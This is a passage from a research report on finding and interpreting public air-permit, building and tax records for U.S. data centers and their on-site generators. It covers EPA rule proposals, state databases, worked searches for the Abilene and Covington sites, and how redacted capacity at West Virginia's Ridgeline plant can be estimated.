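According to Rives, local activists want the state to put all 70 generators under a single major permit because they serve one facility. The two sets of generators are next to each other, so they meet one of the three conditions in the federal rule for counting them as a single source. The dispute is mainly about the other two: whether a power supplier and its only customer are under common control and in the same industry.

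The activists also argued to Georgia's utility commission that if VoltaGrid is an independent energy provider, the commission has to regulate it as one. If they won, VoltaGrid would need either a joint air permit with the data center or a utility review, and either would probably produce a fuller public record. VoltaGrid replied that state utility law doesn't apply to it as a retail electricity supplier. The commission scheduled a hearing for December 9, 2026.

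Regulators elsewhere have accepted similar arrangements. North Carolina approved two separate air permits for a $10 billion data center on August 28, despite the same objection. A day earlier, South Carolina's utility regulators rejected an appeal like the one in Georgia.

The Covington case also shows that a public notice can alert outsiders to a project even when a company builds without waiting for its permit. Georgia's environmental agency posted a notice about the project in November 2025, which led the nonprofit Sustainable Newton to investigate. Its president, Maurice Carter, photographed construction at the site in mid-June 2026. Aerial photographs then showed that VoltaGrid was installing gas generators and that Serverfarm had installed 36 of its 37 diesels, although neither company had an air permit. The state ordered VoltaGrid to stop work in July. Neither company answered Rives's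 requests for comment.

Such notices have become much more common in Georgia. The state has approved 20 minor permits for diesel generators at data centers since January 2025, compared with 17 from 2014 through 2024, according to *Georgia Air Permits Draw Data Center Backlash* (Jones, 2026).

### EPA's proposal on public notice

Since 1973, federal rules have required states to give the public 30 days to comment before approving a new source of air pollution. States must also advertise the project in the affected area and make the developer's information available there or online. In July 2026, EPA proposed dropping this requirement for minor sources, which include most data centers with only backup generators.

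EPA argues that the Clean Air Act explicitly requires public participation only for major sources. For minor sources, the Act calls for states to regulate construction "as necessary" to meet air-quality standards. Some state and local agencies had also told EPA that comments on small projects were few and rarely useful. The comment period on the proposal closed on August 21 with more than 4,200 comments, according to *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026). The rule was still not final in late November.

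A final rule wouldn't end any state's notices by itself. Each state's existing requirements would stay in force until the state revised its air-quality plan, which takes a public hearing and EPA's approval. PSD and Title V permits would keep their federal notice requirements.

The effect would therefore vary by state. Little would change in Texas, where registrations for permits by rule and standard permits already get no individual notice. Ohio takes comments for 30 days on all its construction permits for air pollution sources, but it supports the proposal because it wants the option to adjust the process, according to Rives. If Georgia dropped its notices, residents near a project like Covington's might not learn of the generators until they saw them.

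State and local agencies already give public notice less consistently than the federal rule suggests. When EPA consulted them in 2022 and 2023, many said they didn't offer a 30-day comment period for every minor permit. Some offered it only for certain projects, such as synthetic minor sources, and some never did. Many were surprised that EPA considered the comment period mandatory. A researcher therefore can't assume that a site without a notice has no permit application.

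If a state dropped its notices, the first visible record would appear on the day of approval or later, instead of at least 30 days before. Dropping the notice wouldn't by itself make the application confidential, so Keri Powell of the Southern Environmental Law Center overstated the change when warning, according to Jones, that agencies could issue permits "in secret". But people have to know that a project exists before they can request its file.

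The file might also become less accurate. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Minor New Source Review Program* (2026) argues that public comments catch mistakes in emissions calculations, permit limits and source classification, and that synthetic minor sources need this check most. Without the comment period, opponents might have to raise some of these errors later, when the equipment could already be running. EPA acknowledges that if a state approves a minor permit without notice, challengers may be able to contest it when the site seeks a Title V permit.

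### EPA's proposal on early construction

The other proposal concerns what a developer may build before getting an air permit. Under a 1978 policy, a company waiting for a PSD permit may clear and grade the land, order equipment and store it on the site. It may not lay foundations or underground pipes for the polluting equipment. EPA worried that a regulator would find it hard to refuse a permit once a company had put "equity in the ground", meaning it had already spent heavily on construction.

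EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (May 2026) argues that the Clean Air Act doesn't support that policy. It would require a permit only before work starts on parts of a project that emit pollution or whose only purpose is to support a source of pollution. Developers could build general-purpose structures first, such as a concrete pad or a building that could also serve as a warehouse. EPA concedes that no rule can settle every case in advance, so state and local agencies would have to judge some projects individually.

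The proposal would go further than EPA's September 2025 "core and shell" guidance, which concerned a chip factory in Arizona, by also letting construction of some concrete pads go ahead. EPA's announcement (EPA, 2026) lists data centers and power generation among the projects that would benefit.

EPA had planned to finish the rule by September 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Clarifies Its Interpretation of What Constitutes Begin Actual Construction*. In mid-October, *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026) still described the agency's permitting changes as a mix of guidance, proposals and policy commitments, not final binding rules.

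If EPA adopts the change, developers could file later without delaying construction. In the earlier example, a project with a 12-month review could move from the first row of the table to the second, so its application might appear a year later. A foundation or building shell in a satellite image would be weaker evidence that the site has an air permit. The building permit would more often be the earlier of the two records.

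This would mostly affect large gas plants, because the proposal covers major sources and, in Indian country, minor ones. For an ordinary fleet of backup diesel generators with a minor permit, state rules would still determine how much a developer can build before getting the permit.

EPA has also reduced what outsiders may be able to learn after a gas plant opens. According to Jones, guidance from July 27, 2026, excludes power plants with no connection to the public grid from the Acid Rain Program. Plants in that program report their hourly emissions and fuel use to EPA, which publishes the data. For an off-grid plant such as GW Ranch, the permit would still give the maximum emissions, but the program would provide no hourly record of how much the plant ran.

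## How fast and how completely can outsiders collect the records?

One person can gather the main files for a single data center in a few hours if the state posts them online. If it doesn't, a records request can take a few days to several months. Covering the whole country takes far longer and still leaves gaps. Business Insider asked every state for its permits but found only 56 Equinix data centers, while the company says it has 79.

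### A search in five steps

Suppose a researcher has heard of a project but has no permit number. The search usually goes in this order:

1. **Locate the site.** News reports, company announcements and satellite images can give an address or a point on a map.
2. **Find the applicant's name.** County property records give the landowner, and the state's business register gives that company's address and officers.
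3. **Search the state air database** by address, company and site name, and write down the site's registration number.
4. **Search the local permit portal** for zoning cases, site plans and building permits at the same address.
5. **Request what isn't online** from each agency separately.

Satellite images can help locate a data center whose address is unknown. Epoch AI had read only that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. It searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana. Cooling units outside the walls or on the roof, rows of generators, and a nearby substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse.

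### Finding OpenAI's Abilene campus

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is hard to find by name. According to *The shadow grid is real*, a newsletter article on Texas data centers that generate their own power, the state permit doesn't mention Stargate, OpenAI, Oracle or SoftBank. The five steps get around this:

| Step | Where to look | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the site | Press reports | 5502 Spinks Road, Taylor County |
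| Find the applicant | State building registrations | Abilene DC 1, LLC and Crusoe Energy Systems, with the same contact person |
| Search the air database | Map search, file archive and list of pending applications | "Longhorn Data Center", RN112029061 |
| Search for building records | State building registrations again | Floor area and planned dates for each building |
| Request the rest | TCEQ, the state regulator | Correspondence and pollution modeling |

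Until March 2025, a researcher could easily have been stuck at the third step. TCEQ's permit search required an ID number, so its main users were the agency's own staff and people who already knew its systems, according to TCEQ's *Ready, Set, Permit!* (2025). The map that replaced it accepts an address, a company name or a type of activity, and shows five years of complaints, investigations and violation notices. Many documents are still in a separate archive, and TCEQ lists making more of them available through the map as future work.

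For air permits, TCEQ's quick guide says to search the archive by permit number or registration number. Construction and operating permits have separate searches, so a researcher who runs only one will miss part of the file. Cleanview found 312 pages on the Abilene campus among the operating permits. A general TCEQ guide (2022) says the registration number may be the least effective search term, because site names change. At Abilene, however, the number stayed the same when the owner changed.

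TCEQ's (2026) list of pending applications includes one for Crusoe's Longhorn Data Center, received on November 7, 2025. This is probably the request for 41 more turbines, because the entry includes the permit numbers of a major source. The application was still pending on October 13, 2026, more than 11 months later. The list also includes a "Project Longhorn" from a different applicant, Schlachter Realty. That entry doesn't describe the project, so a researcher would have to check its address before adding it to the Abilene file.

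As a last step, outsiders can request correspondence between the agency and the applicant, staff emails and modeling that isn't online, according to *Find, Track & Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers* (Guerra and Rose, 2026), a guide by two Texas advocates. They suggest allowing ten business days for an answer.

A narrow request is cheap. TCEQ's *Public Information Request Form* (2019) promises to fill requests of up to $40 and send an invoice. Above $40, the requester must accept a written estimate first, and above $100, must also pay half in advance. The Texas Attorney General's Office's *Charges for Public Information* allows 10 cents a page, $15 an hour for labor and another 20% of the labor cost for overhead. At those rates, a paper copy of a 312-page file that took an hour to find would cost $49.20:

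- 312 pages × $0.10 = $31.20
- 1 hour of labor + 20% overhead = $18.00

A request for "any and all" records on a company will probably produce a large cost estimate, according to TCEQ's *Tips for Requesting Public Information*. If the request covers confidential material, the agency normally asks the attorney general for a ruling, which can take 60 business days (about three months) or more. Researchers in a hurry can ask for the non-confidential records first.

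### What different states put online

Texas posts many applications while they are under review, whereas Virginia's list covers permits only after approval.

In Texas, anyone can open the full application package for a pending permit from a link on TCEQ's list, according to the agency's *Viewing and Understanding a Pending Application* (2024). The list, on TCEQ's *Pending Air Permits* page, includes standard permits and individually reviewed ones once the agency has confirmed that the application is complete, but not permits by rule. A gas plant seeking a standard permit gets no public notice of its own, but it should appear on the list during the weeks of review, which partly makes up for the lack of notice.

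TCEQ's schedule for updating the list is less clear. *The shadow grid is real* describes a text file that the agency updates every Friday. The web version from October 13, 2026, had a data stamp of Friday, August 28, but included an application received on September 25. The matching list of operating permits from TCEQ (2026) was stamped Thursday, October 8. Researchers should therefore save a copy each week and compare the entries rather than rely on the stamp. Guerra and Rose also recommend the agency's email lists for public notices and link to a guide to more than 30 TCEQ databases.

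Virginia's list is easier to use because every entry is a data center. Before it existed, reporters and nonprofits had to keep requesting the same information, according to a Piedmont Environmental Council statement in Virginia Mercury (2024). New permits appear fairly quickly. Virginia DEQ's September 8, 2026, version includes a permit from August 13.

The wait before approval is longer. Vantage applied for a permit for the generators and turbines at its VA2 site on March 6, 2023, according to Virginia DEQ, and the list gives September 15 of that year as the permit date. Someone who checked only issued permits would have learned of the equipment six months late. Because of this gap, Oil & Gas Watch needed a freedom of information request to find the 19 applications from spring 2026.

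Oklahoma, like Texas, shows applications early. Oklahoma DEQ's *Active Air Permit Application Listing* covers every air permit under review, and each ID number shows the application year and permit type.

Oregon DEQ posts permits and review reports as text-searchable files that users can find by company name or permit number. Ehrlich used Oregon's permits to build a database of every generator at 14 Amazon data centers (*How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*, 2026). She couldn't do the same for Google because the state had agreed to keep Google's generator list private.

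Ohio also has a searchable database and issues separate permits to install and to operate equipment, according to The Brockovich Report. Virginia's list leaves out applications that Texas and Oklahoma would show, and two companies in Oregon can have very different public files. The newsletter is therefore too optimistic when it says that every state has such a search and that only the interface varies, not the data.

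In Georgia, public notices and draft permits are a good place to start, as the Covington case showed. Indiana's environmental agency has an online archive, the Virtual File Cabinet. In Mississippi, the most detailed records of xAI's turbines were emails, some of which became public only through a records request.

Legal deadlines for answering a records request also differ by state. Georgia gives agencies three business days, although they can set a later date for records that aren't ready. Virginia gives them five working days, plus seven more if they need them. Mississippi gives them seven working days, which they can extend to 14. Indiana agencies must respond to a written request within seven days but only have to produce the records within a "reasonable time". Ohio's law sets no fixed number of days.

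### Connecting the applicant to an operator

Many applicants are companies that few people have heard of. Virginia's list of data centers includes Nova Mango Farms LLC, in Prince William County, whose name doesn't suggest a data center. Meta has used the name Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview.

Sometimes the agency links subsidiaries to their parent company. Virginia's list puts "Digital Realty" in front of the names of two subsidiaries, Lemur Properties and Porpoise Ventures. But it lists VADATA Inc, an Amazon subsidiary, without the parent's name, so a search for "Amazon" would miss one of the company's sites.

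Otherwise the researcher has to look for details that two records share. A shared registration number, street address or company email domain, like crusoe.ai at Abilene, is strong evidence that the records are linked. Tax records can help too. *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, from the same newsletter as the article on Abilene, cites an entry in the Texas comptroller's list of data centers that pairs the site name "HEL02 DC" with the company Galaxy Helios II LLC.

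Similar names are weaker evidence. A generator supplier's representative, asked about orders for Abilene, mentioned "Abilene DC3, DC4, DC8". The campus has eight buildings, so these labels may just be building numbers, but *The shadow grid is real* infers from them that at least eight legal entities file for the campus.

The article also argues that no public database connects the name on the Abilene permit to the name in the news. That is true for exact-name searches, but the connection is easier to find than the article suggests. TCEQ's pending list puts Crusoe's name beside "Longhorn Data Center", and press reports identify Crusoe as the developer of the Stargate campus.

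A data center's customer is harder to identify than its developer. Even when Epoch AI has analyzed a building well, it sometimes can't tell which company uses the computers or how much of the site that company rents. Permits seldom include this information because the regulator only needs to know who is responsible for the generators.

For an on-site power plant, the applicant's name can also indicate who owns the plant. If the data center's operator holds the permit, it probably owns the plant, according to The Brockovich Report. If the applicant is a power company, as with VoltaGrid in Covington, the data center may be buying electricity from it.

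### How complete is Business Insider's collection?

In the broadest attempt so far, Business Insider requested the air permits for data-center generators from all 50 states and Washington, DC, and used federal industry codes to help identify the facilities. Searching by code can find sites that a search by company name would miss, such as the Apple site under the name Platypus Development LLC.

Business Insider's first map, in 2025, had 1,240 sites. The update, *See if there's a data center near you with our new interactive tracker* (2026), has 1,416 sites in 45 states and Washington, DC. It covers permits issued through December 2025 but came out on June 8, 2026, so its newest permits were already more than five months old. The five missing states may have only small data centers whose generators need no permit.

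Two companies' own counts provide a check:

| Company | Sites in Business Insider's data | Company's count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinix | 56 | 79 | 23 too few |
| Meta | 38 | 28 | 10 too many |

Business Insider gives no reason for the Equinix gap. A likely cause is that one permit can cover several buildings. Equinix has eight registration numbers on Virginia's list, but one covers "CU 1-4" and another covers "DC-21/DC-22", so the eight cover at least 12 data centers. If the same ratio held nationwide, Equinix's 79 data centers would appear as about 53 permitted sites, close to the 56 that Business Insider found.

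That match could be luck. Other possible causes are that Equinix rents space in buildings where the landlord holds the permit, or that some states left files out of their replies. Equinix's count also includes data centers under construction, some of which may not have had a permit by December 2025.

For Meta, by contrast, the error was an overcount. Meta says that some of the 38 sites are offices, which can have backup generators for small servers. Business Insider kept them because their permits had industry codes associated with data centers. They make up only 0.2% of its estimate of Meta's electricity use, so they inflate the number of sites much more than the total power.

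The Equinix gap may also matter less for capacity than it seems. A permit that covers four buildings should list the generators for all four, so a researcher who counts them as one site still gets the right number of megawatts. But if permits are missing, the researcher misses that capacity too. A fair test would compare the generator lists with the company's own inventory, but neither company has published its inventory.

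Other counts are larger but less consistent. The Texas Tribune lists at least 596 operating and planned data centers in Texas alone. It combined two commercial databases with its own reporting and reader tips, and warns that the list is incomplete and may contain duplicates. Floodlight counts around 500 in the state, with about 300 operating and 200 in development. Neither count can be used to calculate what share of Texas sites Business Insider found, because both include planned projects that may not have a permit yet.

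Nearly 2,000 projects are waiting for grid connections, and about 90% of them are data centers. The Tribune treats this as a strong sign that its count is too low, but the evidence is weaker than that because some of the projects are speculative and may never be built.

### Where sites drop out of the record

Searching by industry code wrongly includes offices like Meta's and can miss a power plant that serves a data center, because the plant's owner may list its business as electricity generation. SpaceX used a data-processing code for its Brownsville turbines, but another company could have chosen a different code for the same machines.

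Separate power companies increasingly make it hard to find data centers by name. On TCEQ's list of pending applications, at least 22 entries have a permit number starting with "GHGPSDTX", the prefix for large new sources of greenhouse gases or major changes to existing ones. A search for "data center" finds three of them (Longhorn, Goodnight and a Nexus site in Hubbard) but misses Fermi's Project Matador and VoltaGrid's "ABI-1 Electric Generating Unit". ABI is the code for Abilene's airport, so the name suggests where the unit is, but it doesn't identify the customer.

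Searching for the prefix returns all five, along with chemical plants, gas-export terminals and an oil terminal. It also returns power plants with names such as Kilby, North Royal Energy Center and Caprock Ranch Energy Facility. The list doesn't show whether these would supply a data center or the grid, so a researcher has to open each application.

Equipment that is exempt from permitting may have no permit to collect. Even a complete collection of Mississippi permits would not have included xAI's first turbines at Southaven. Business Insider requested permits for backup generators, so it separately marked the sites where it had also found a permit for a dedicated power plant.

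Nobody is responsible for combining the agencies' files, even when each file is complete. TCEQ won't forward a request to another government body, so a researcher in Texas has to ask the city and county separately. *The shadow grid is real* points out that the state's grid operator tracks projects seeking a grid connection, while TCEQ tracks equipment that burns fuel. A data center with its own gas plant and no grid connection would appear only in TCEQ's files.

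Virginia's air files have at least one link to local records. For Vantage's VA2 site, Loudoun County sent the state a form on whether the site was suitable, and the state recorded the date. Such a form can lead a researcher to the right county planning case, but the two files are still in separate places.

Some outside groups now connect these records themselves. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* describes a tracker that combines Virginia's air permits with county land-use cases and property records from Loudoun, Prince William, Fairfax and other counties. The tracker also matches sites using EPA's facility registry and links every record to its source. County property records are useful because a parcel's location stays the same when the company's name changes.

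### The labor, and what AI tools have changed

Three people spent most of a summer compiling Cleanview's first list of more than 500 planned data centers. If each worked full-time for ten weeks, that is 1,200 hours, or about 2.4 hours per site. Cleanview sells access to the data, so it has a reason to emphasize the effort, but the figure is believable given that they read hundreds of permit files.

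Time per site varied widely around this average, depending on the source. According to Cleanview, finding one project in an environmental permit might lead to another 20 on the developer's website. Investor presentations from publicly traded companies often gave the exact megawatts and the timing of each phase. Compiling a list from permits alone would have taken more time per site.

Checking the figures adds to the work. Ehrlich sent Amazon her early emissions figures for its 14 Oregon sites, and the company replied that its own were much lower but didn't explain why. She then found and corrected an error in her calculations, and Amazon didn't challenge the math in the final version. A researcher with hundreds of sites can't check each one that carefully.

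Epoch AI now often uses AI tools to find local permit databases and look for documents about a particular data center. When satellite images aren't enough, the tools also search for a more precise address, which they often find in a permit. Epoch AI's staff still do some of the searching and reading by hand.

Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025, its database included an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in use, with a range of 30 to 79%.

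AI tools don't account for all of that increase, because Epoch AI has also expanded its use of satellite images. The percentage measures computing power, not the number of sites, so adding a few very large campuses can raise it a lot. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW may be missing. It doesn't report how many hours the AI tools save.

The tools help most with the work Cleanview spent its summer on, such as reading long files and finding company names that share an address. They can't read a document that a local government hasn't posted, and Epoch AI finds no permits online for some data centers. For those sites, the speed of the search still depends on how quickly an official answers a records request.

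## What is withheld from the public file?

Most companies leave their generators' capacity in the public copy of an air permit. But an applicant can ask the regulator to black it out as a trade secret, and some regulators agree. In some states, agencies can also withhold building plans for security reasons, and for six months in 2026 Ohio made confidential most of the information companies gave local governments when applying for tax breaks.

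### Trade secrets and "emission data"

The Clean Air Act lets companies keep trade secrets out of the public file, with an exception for "emission data". EPA's *Special rules governing certain information obtained under the Clean Air Act* (2014) define emission data as:

- information necessary to determine what a source has emitted, how much and how often
- information necessary to determine what a source is authorized to emit, including how it operates "to the extent necessary"
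- a general description of the source, to the extent necessary to identify it and distinguish it from others

A site's yearly limit in tons is plainly emission data. The word "necessary" leaves room to argue about the machines behind the limit:

| Item | Argument for disclosure | Argument for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Generator rating | The tonnage depends on it | A fuel limit for the whole site gives the tonnage without it |
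| Make and model | The manufacturer's emission rate depends on it | The permit can state the emission rate and require tests |
| Running hours | They describe how the source operates | A fuel limit can replace them |

EPA (2011) decided which data in companies' greenhouse gas reports would be confidential, but it put off a final decision on "inputs to emission equations".

The federal rule covers information that EPA collects. State agencies, which issue most of the permits, apply their own rules, and North Carolina's uses the federal definition. Abraczinskas (2022), in *Procedures for Confidential Business Information (CBI) Requests*, tells the state's air-quality staff to require a complete copy, a redacted copy and a written justification, which is public. The agency has 180 days to decide and keeps the material confidential until it does. Some minor permits take only weeks, so a company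 could have its permit before the agency rules on its redactions.

### How often companies hide capacity

Business Insider found generator capacity fully or partly redacted in 19 permits across 10 states. That is less than 2% of the sites on its map, so the redactions barely affect a national total. They matter much more for an estimate of Google's capacity, because Google holds 12 of the 19 permits. Oregon keeps Google's generator list private, but Google's Virginia application for Project Raspberry gave the capacity.

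A researcher can often recover a rough figure from what remains. Suppose Microsoft had blacked out the ratings in its Gainesville permit, which total 62.75 MW:

| What remains | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly NOx limit | 90 tons ÷ 0.5 tons per MW, the Virginia average | 180 MW |
| Hourly NOx limits | 1,173 pounds ÷ 6.4 grams per kWh | 83 MW |
| Number of generators | 21 × 2.5 MW, the Virginia average | 53 MW |

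Hourly emission limits and the number of engines give a much closer estimate of capacity than yearly tonnage does. If the company also withholds the number of engines, a reader can count them from a table of exhaust stacks or an aerial photograph. Stack diameter and exhaust flow can help distinguish large engines from small ones.

### The Ridgeline redactions

On March 18, 2025, the Virginia company Fundamental Data applied to build the Ridgeline gas plant near Thomas and Davis in Tucker County, West Virginia. The company blacked out the number of turbines, their manufacturer and all the inputs to its emissions calculations, according to the *Notice of Appeal* (2025) by Tucker United, West Virginia Highlands Conservancy and Sierra Club.

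After hundreds of public comments, lawyers at the state's Department of Environmental Protection wrote to Fundamental Data in late April that the redacted material might be emission data. In its reply of May 7, *Confidential Business Information* (2025), the company argued that the part of the definition of emission data about past emissions can't apply, because an unbuilt plant has emitted nothing. It also argued that the "source" is the whole plant, so the public is entitled to the plant's total emissions but not to those of each turbine. Finally, it argued that the state could set enforceable limits without publishing the redacted details.

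The department accepted the redactions five days later. Tucker United's *Notice of Appeal* (2025) complains that it did so "without debate", but the department later published its reasons. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Engineering Evaluation / Fact Sheet* relies on a state rule that allows even information essential for determining emissions to stay confidential if there is a "readily available non-confidential alternative". The department decided that plant-wide totals for fuel, heat input, running hours and emissions met this condition. The rule gives an applicant a stronger case for confidentiality than the wording of the federal definition does, because a regulator can nearly always replace a list of machines with a total.

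The challenges have produced several decisions, but no court ruling on the redactions themselves:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| August 15, 2025 | The department issues the final permit |
| September 4, 2025 | The state's Air Quality Board dismisses an appeal over the redactions because it concerned a draft permit |
| February 5, 2026 | The board rejects all but one objection to the final permit |
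| August 26, 2026 | An appeals court dismisses both cases |

The residents' coalition Tucker United and the West Virginia Highlands Conservancy took part in both cases, joined by Friends of Blackwater in the first and Sierra Club in the second. The board let the groups' lawyer and expert witness see the unredacted material before its February decision, according to West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *Tucker County residents condemn Air Quality Board refusal to reclassify air permit*, but the public still can't see it.

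The board upheld only one objection, and in response it ordered extra stack testing once the plant is running. Schulz's *Regulators Reaffirm Approval For Microgrid Generator, Data Center In Tucker County* quotes the board's finding that the plant's potential to emit "greatly exceeds the limits contained in the permit".

The appeals court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over either case, according to Coyne (2026) in *WV Intermediate Court dismisses environmental groups’ challenges to Fundamental Data permit*, so it did not decide the merits. The groups had pointed out in their appeal that state law has "conflicting provisions" on where such cases go, according to the Intermediate Court of Appeals of West Virginia's *Order* (2026). The court also held that the final permit had made the dispute over the draft moot. But the trade-secret question can still be reviewed in an appeal of the final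 permit, according to West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *Groups seek a hearing after procedural dismissals in Fundamental Data permit appeals*.

### What the Ridgeline file still shows

The department concluded that nobody could reasonably work out the confidential information from the published totals. For the number of turbines, that seems to be wrong. The application proposed a limit of 61,320 turbine-hours a year on gas, or 25,000 on diesel, counting each turbine's hours separately. The department's review gives hourly emissions with every turbine running, and yearly emissions under the limits. Dividing the yearly figure by the hourly one gives the hours for the whole plant:

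- **Gas:** 71.44 tons of fine particles ÷ 23.3 pounds an hour = 6,132 hours, and 61,320 ÷ 6,132 = 10 turbines.
- **Diesel:** 93.13 tons of NOx, excluding startups and shutdowns, ÷ 74.5 pounds an hour = 2,500 hours, and 25,000 ÷ 2,500 = 10 turbines.

Two fuels and two pollutants give the same whole number, so Ridgeline almost certainly has ten turbines of the same size on paper.

The plant's capacity can be estimated from its heat input, which the department gives as 5,650 million Btu an hour. The turbines have equipment that makes steam from their exhaust heat. If that steam drives more generators, the plant would produce about 810 MW at a typical combined-cycle heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kWh. The gas turbines alone would produce about 590 MW at 9,500 Btu per kWh. A researcher could narrow down the turbine model by comparing each turbine's heat input, about 565 million Btu an hour, with manufacturers'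 data sheets.

Other published figures for Ridgeline differ widely. Tucker County Transparency, an anonymous local website, uses 785 MW, which fits the combined-cycle estimate. Marcellus Drilling News' *Antis Challenge Gas-Fired Data Center Approval in Tucker County, WV* gives 1,656 MW. That is exactly the fuel's heat input converted to megawatts, so the plant could reach it only by turning all the heat into electricity. *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia* (Patel, 2026) describes a much larger planned complex, of which the permitted plant would be less than a fifth.

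The hours limit may also indicate the load. It equals the hours of seven turbines running all year, which would leave three as spares. At the combined-cycle estimate, seven turbines could supply about 565 MW continuously. The plant could therefore power a data center around the clock if the load stayed below that level and the turbines ran on gas, although the challengers argue that a plant with limited hours can't do so.

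Their objection to the hidden calculations is stronger. At full output all year, Ridgeline would emit about 135 tons of NOx, or 0.17 tons per megawatt at 810 MW, less than half the rate at GW Ranch in Texas. At GW Ranch's rate, Ridgeline's seven turbines would emit about 210 tons a year, twice the 100-ton threshold that applies to the plant. The comparison is rough because the GW Ranch total may include startups and other equipment. Ridgeline's turbines may be that clean, but the manufacturer's data that would show it is redacted.

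These assumptions can have a very large effect. Tucker County Transparency calculates that the plant could average only 90 MW within its carbon monoxide limit. That calculation uses an emission rate about 13 times the one in the department's review, and the public can't check which rate is more accurate.

### Why the permit names no user

The Ridgeline permit names no user because Fundamental Data didn't identify one and the air rules didn't require it to. The department says that the application "did not include a data center" and that leaving out the user is no reason to deny a permit. The plant's industry code is for fossil-fuel power generation, not data processing.

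Other documents give good evidence of the plant's purpose. According to the challengers' appeal, Fundamental Data has publicly linked the plant to a data-center campus that would be one of the world's largest. In its letter defending the redactions, the company also cites global competition in AI.

A later filing may have to identify who uses Ridgeline's power, because whether the company needs an Acid Rain permit or a Title V permit depends partly on who receives it. The state's permit requires Ridgeline to comply with those programs if they apply. Until then, local records may not identify the user either, because projects certified under West Virginia's 2025 law avoid local zoning review.

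### Building plans and security

Some state laws also let agencies withhold building plans to protect a building from attack. These exemptions matter for estimating capacity mainly because they can cover electrical drawings.

Section 119.071 of the Florida Statutes exempts plans that show the internal layout or structure of several kinds of private building, including industrial complexes and office developments. It doesn't exempt site plans submitted for zoning or land-development approval. If a data center falls into one of these categories, a researcher should still be able to get its floor area and the position of its generator yard, but perhaps not its electrical drawings.

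Section 2.2-3705.2 of the Code of Virginia lets agencies withhold drawings that reveal electrical, ventilation or utility systems if disclosure would jeopardize the safety or security of certain buildings or the people in them. The private buildings it lists are offices, apartment buildings and shops, so an agency might have to decide whether a data center qualifies.

Neither exemption is a good reason to redact a generator's rating from an air permit. An attacker could learn more from an aerial photograph of the generators than from their output in megawatts.

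### Ohio's six months of wider secrecy

Ohio briefly went much further with records connected to tax incentives. Under the version of Ohio Revised Code's *Section 9.66* (2026) that took effect on March 20, all information that applicants for economic development assistance submitted to local governments, port authorities or tax incentive review councils was confidential, even in anonymized form. The section doesn't mention data centers, but it applied to any that sought local tax breaks.

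Lawmakers added the clause late to a bill mainly about college athletes' endorsement contracts, according to *House Bill 184* (2026), a bulletin from the County Commissioners Association of Ohio. The association warned that the clause's scope was unclear and that officials who disclosed records covered by it might face penalties. Read literally, the clause could have covered a site plan if the company that filed it was also seeking a tax break. It would probably have kept documents like the Texas abatement records for Crusoe's Goodnight project from the public.

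Ohio's legislature narrowed the confidentiality clause on June 10, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ohio HB 479 to Narrow Confidentiality Rules for Economic Development Assistance* (2026). Since September 23, the clause in the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 9.66* (2026) has covered only "individualized compensation and payroll information" and anything taken from it. It no longer covers floor area, investment or power demand, so a researcher whose request failed in the summer has reason to ask again.

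Other limits remain in Ohio. Ohio Revised Code's *Confidential information* closes trade secrets and financial information that employers give to port authorities, and it keeps their other filings closed until they commit to a project. A separate bill would have stated that nondisclosure agreements don't override public records law, according to Route Fifty's *Ohio lawmakers introduce sweeping new data center legislation* (2026). It failed on the same day that lawmakers narrowed the confidentiality clause, as reported by Donaldson (2026), in *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?*

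### The reasons for secrecy, and the replies

Fundamental Data gives competition as its main reason for withholding information. In its letter, the company argues that the number and arrangement of its power sources give it an advantage over rivals, and that investors will avoid West Virginia if the state can't protect such information. It also cites nondisclosure agreements with its suppliers.

Evidence from Texas weakens the competition argument. Public files there list Crusoe's and SpaceX's turbines by model and output, and both companies have kept building. Fundamental Data may have an unusual design that deserves protection, but the number of turbines is hard to justify as a trade secret when anyone can calculate it from the public file.

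Land prices are a better reason for secrecy early in a project. A developer assembling a site from several parcels may have to pay more once the owners learn who is buying and how much land the developer needs. This reason mostly disappears after the purchase, and it applies more to the buyer's name and plans than to a generator's rating. In August 2026, Fundamental Data's representative Casey Chapman defended keeping the terms of a land deal private. According to Ray, Chapman said, "Private is not the same thing as secret," and added that the public has every right to know what the plant may emit.

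Residents reply that knowing the limit isn't enough if they can't check whether the plant will meet it. The board's order for extra tests somewhat supports their point. Ohio state representative Adam Bird objects to nondisclosure agreements more broadly, and says he never signed one in 11 years as a local official. "Secrecy breeds distrust amongst the taxpayers," he said, according to the Ohio State University Farm Office.

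How much redactions limit researchers depends on what a company hides. Ridgeline's redactions left enough totals to estimate its capacity but not to verify its emission rates. If the plant opens, the results of its stack tests should be public, because they will measure the turbines' actual emissions.
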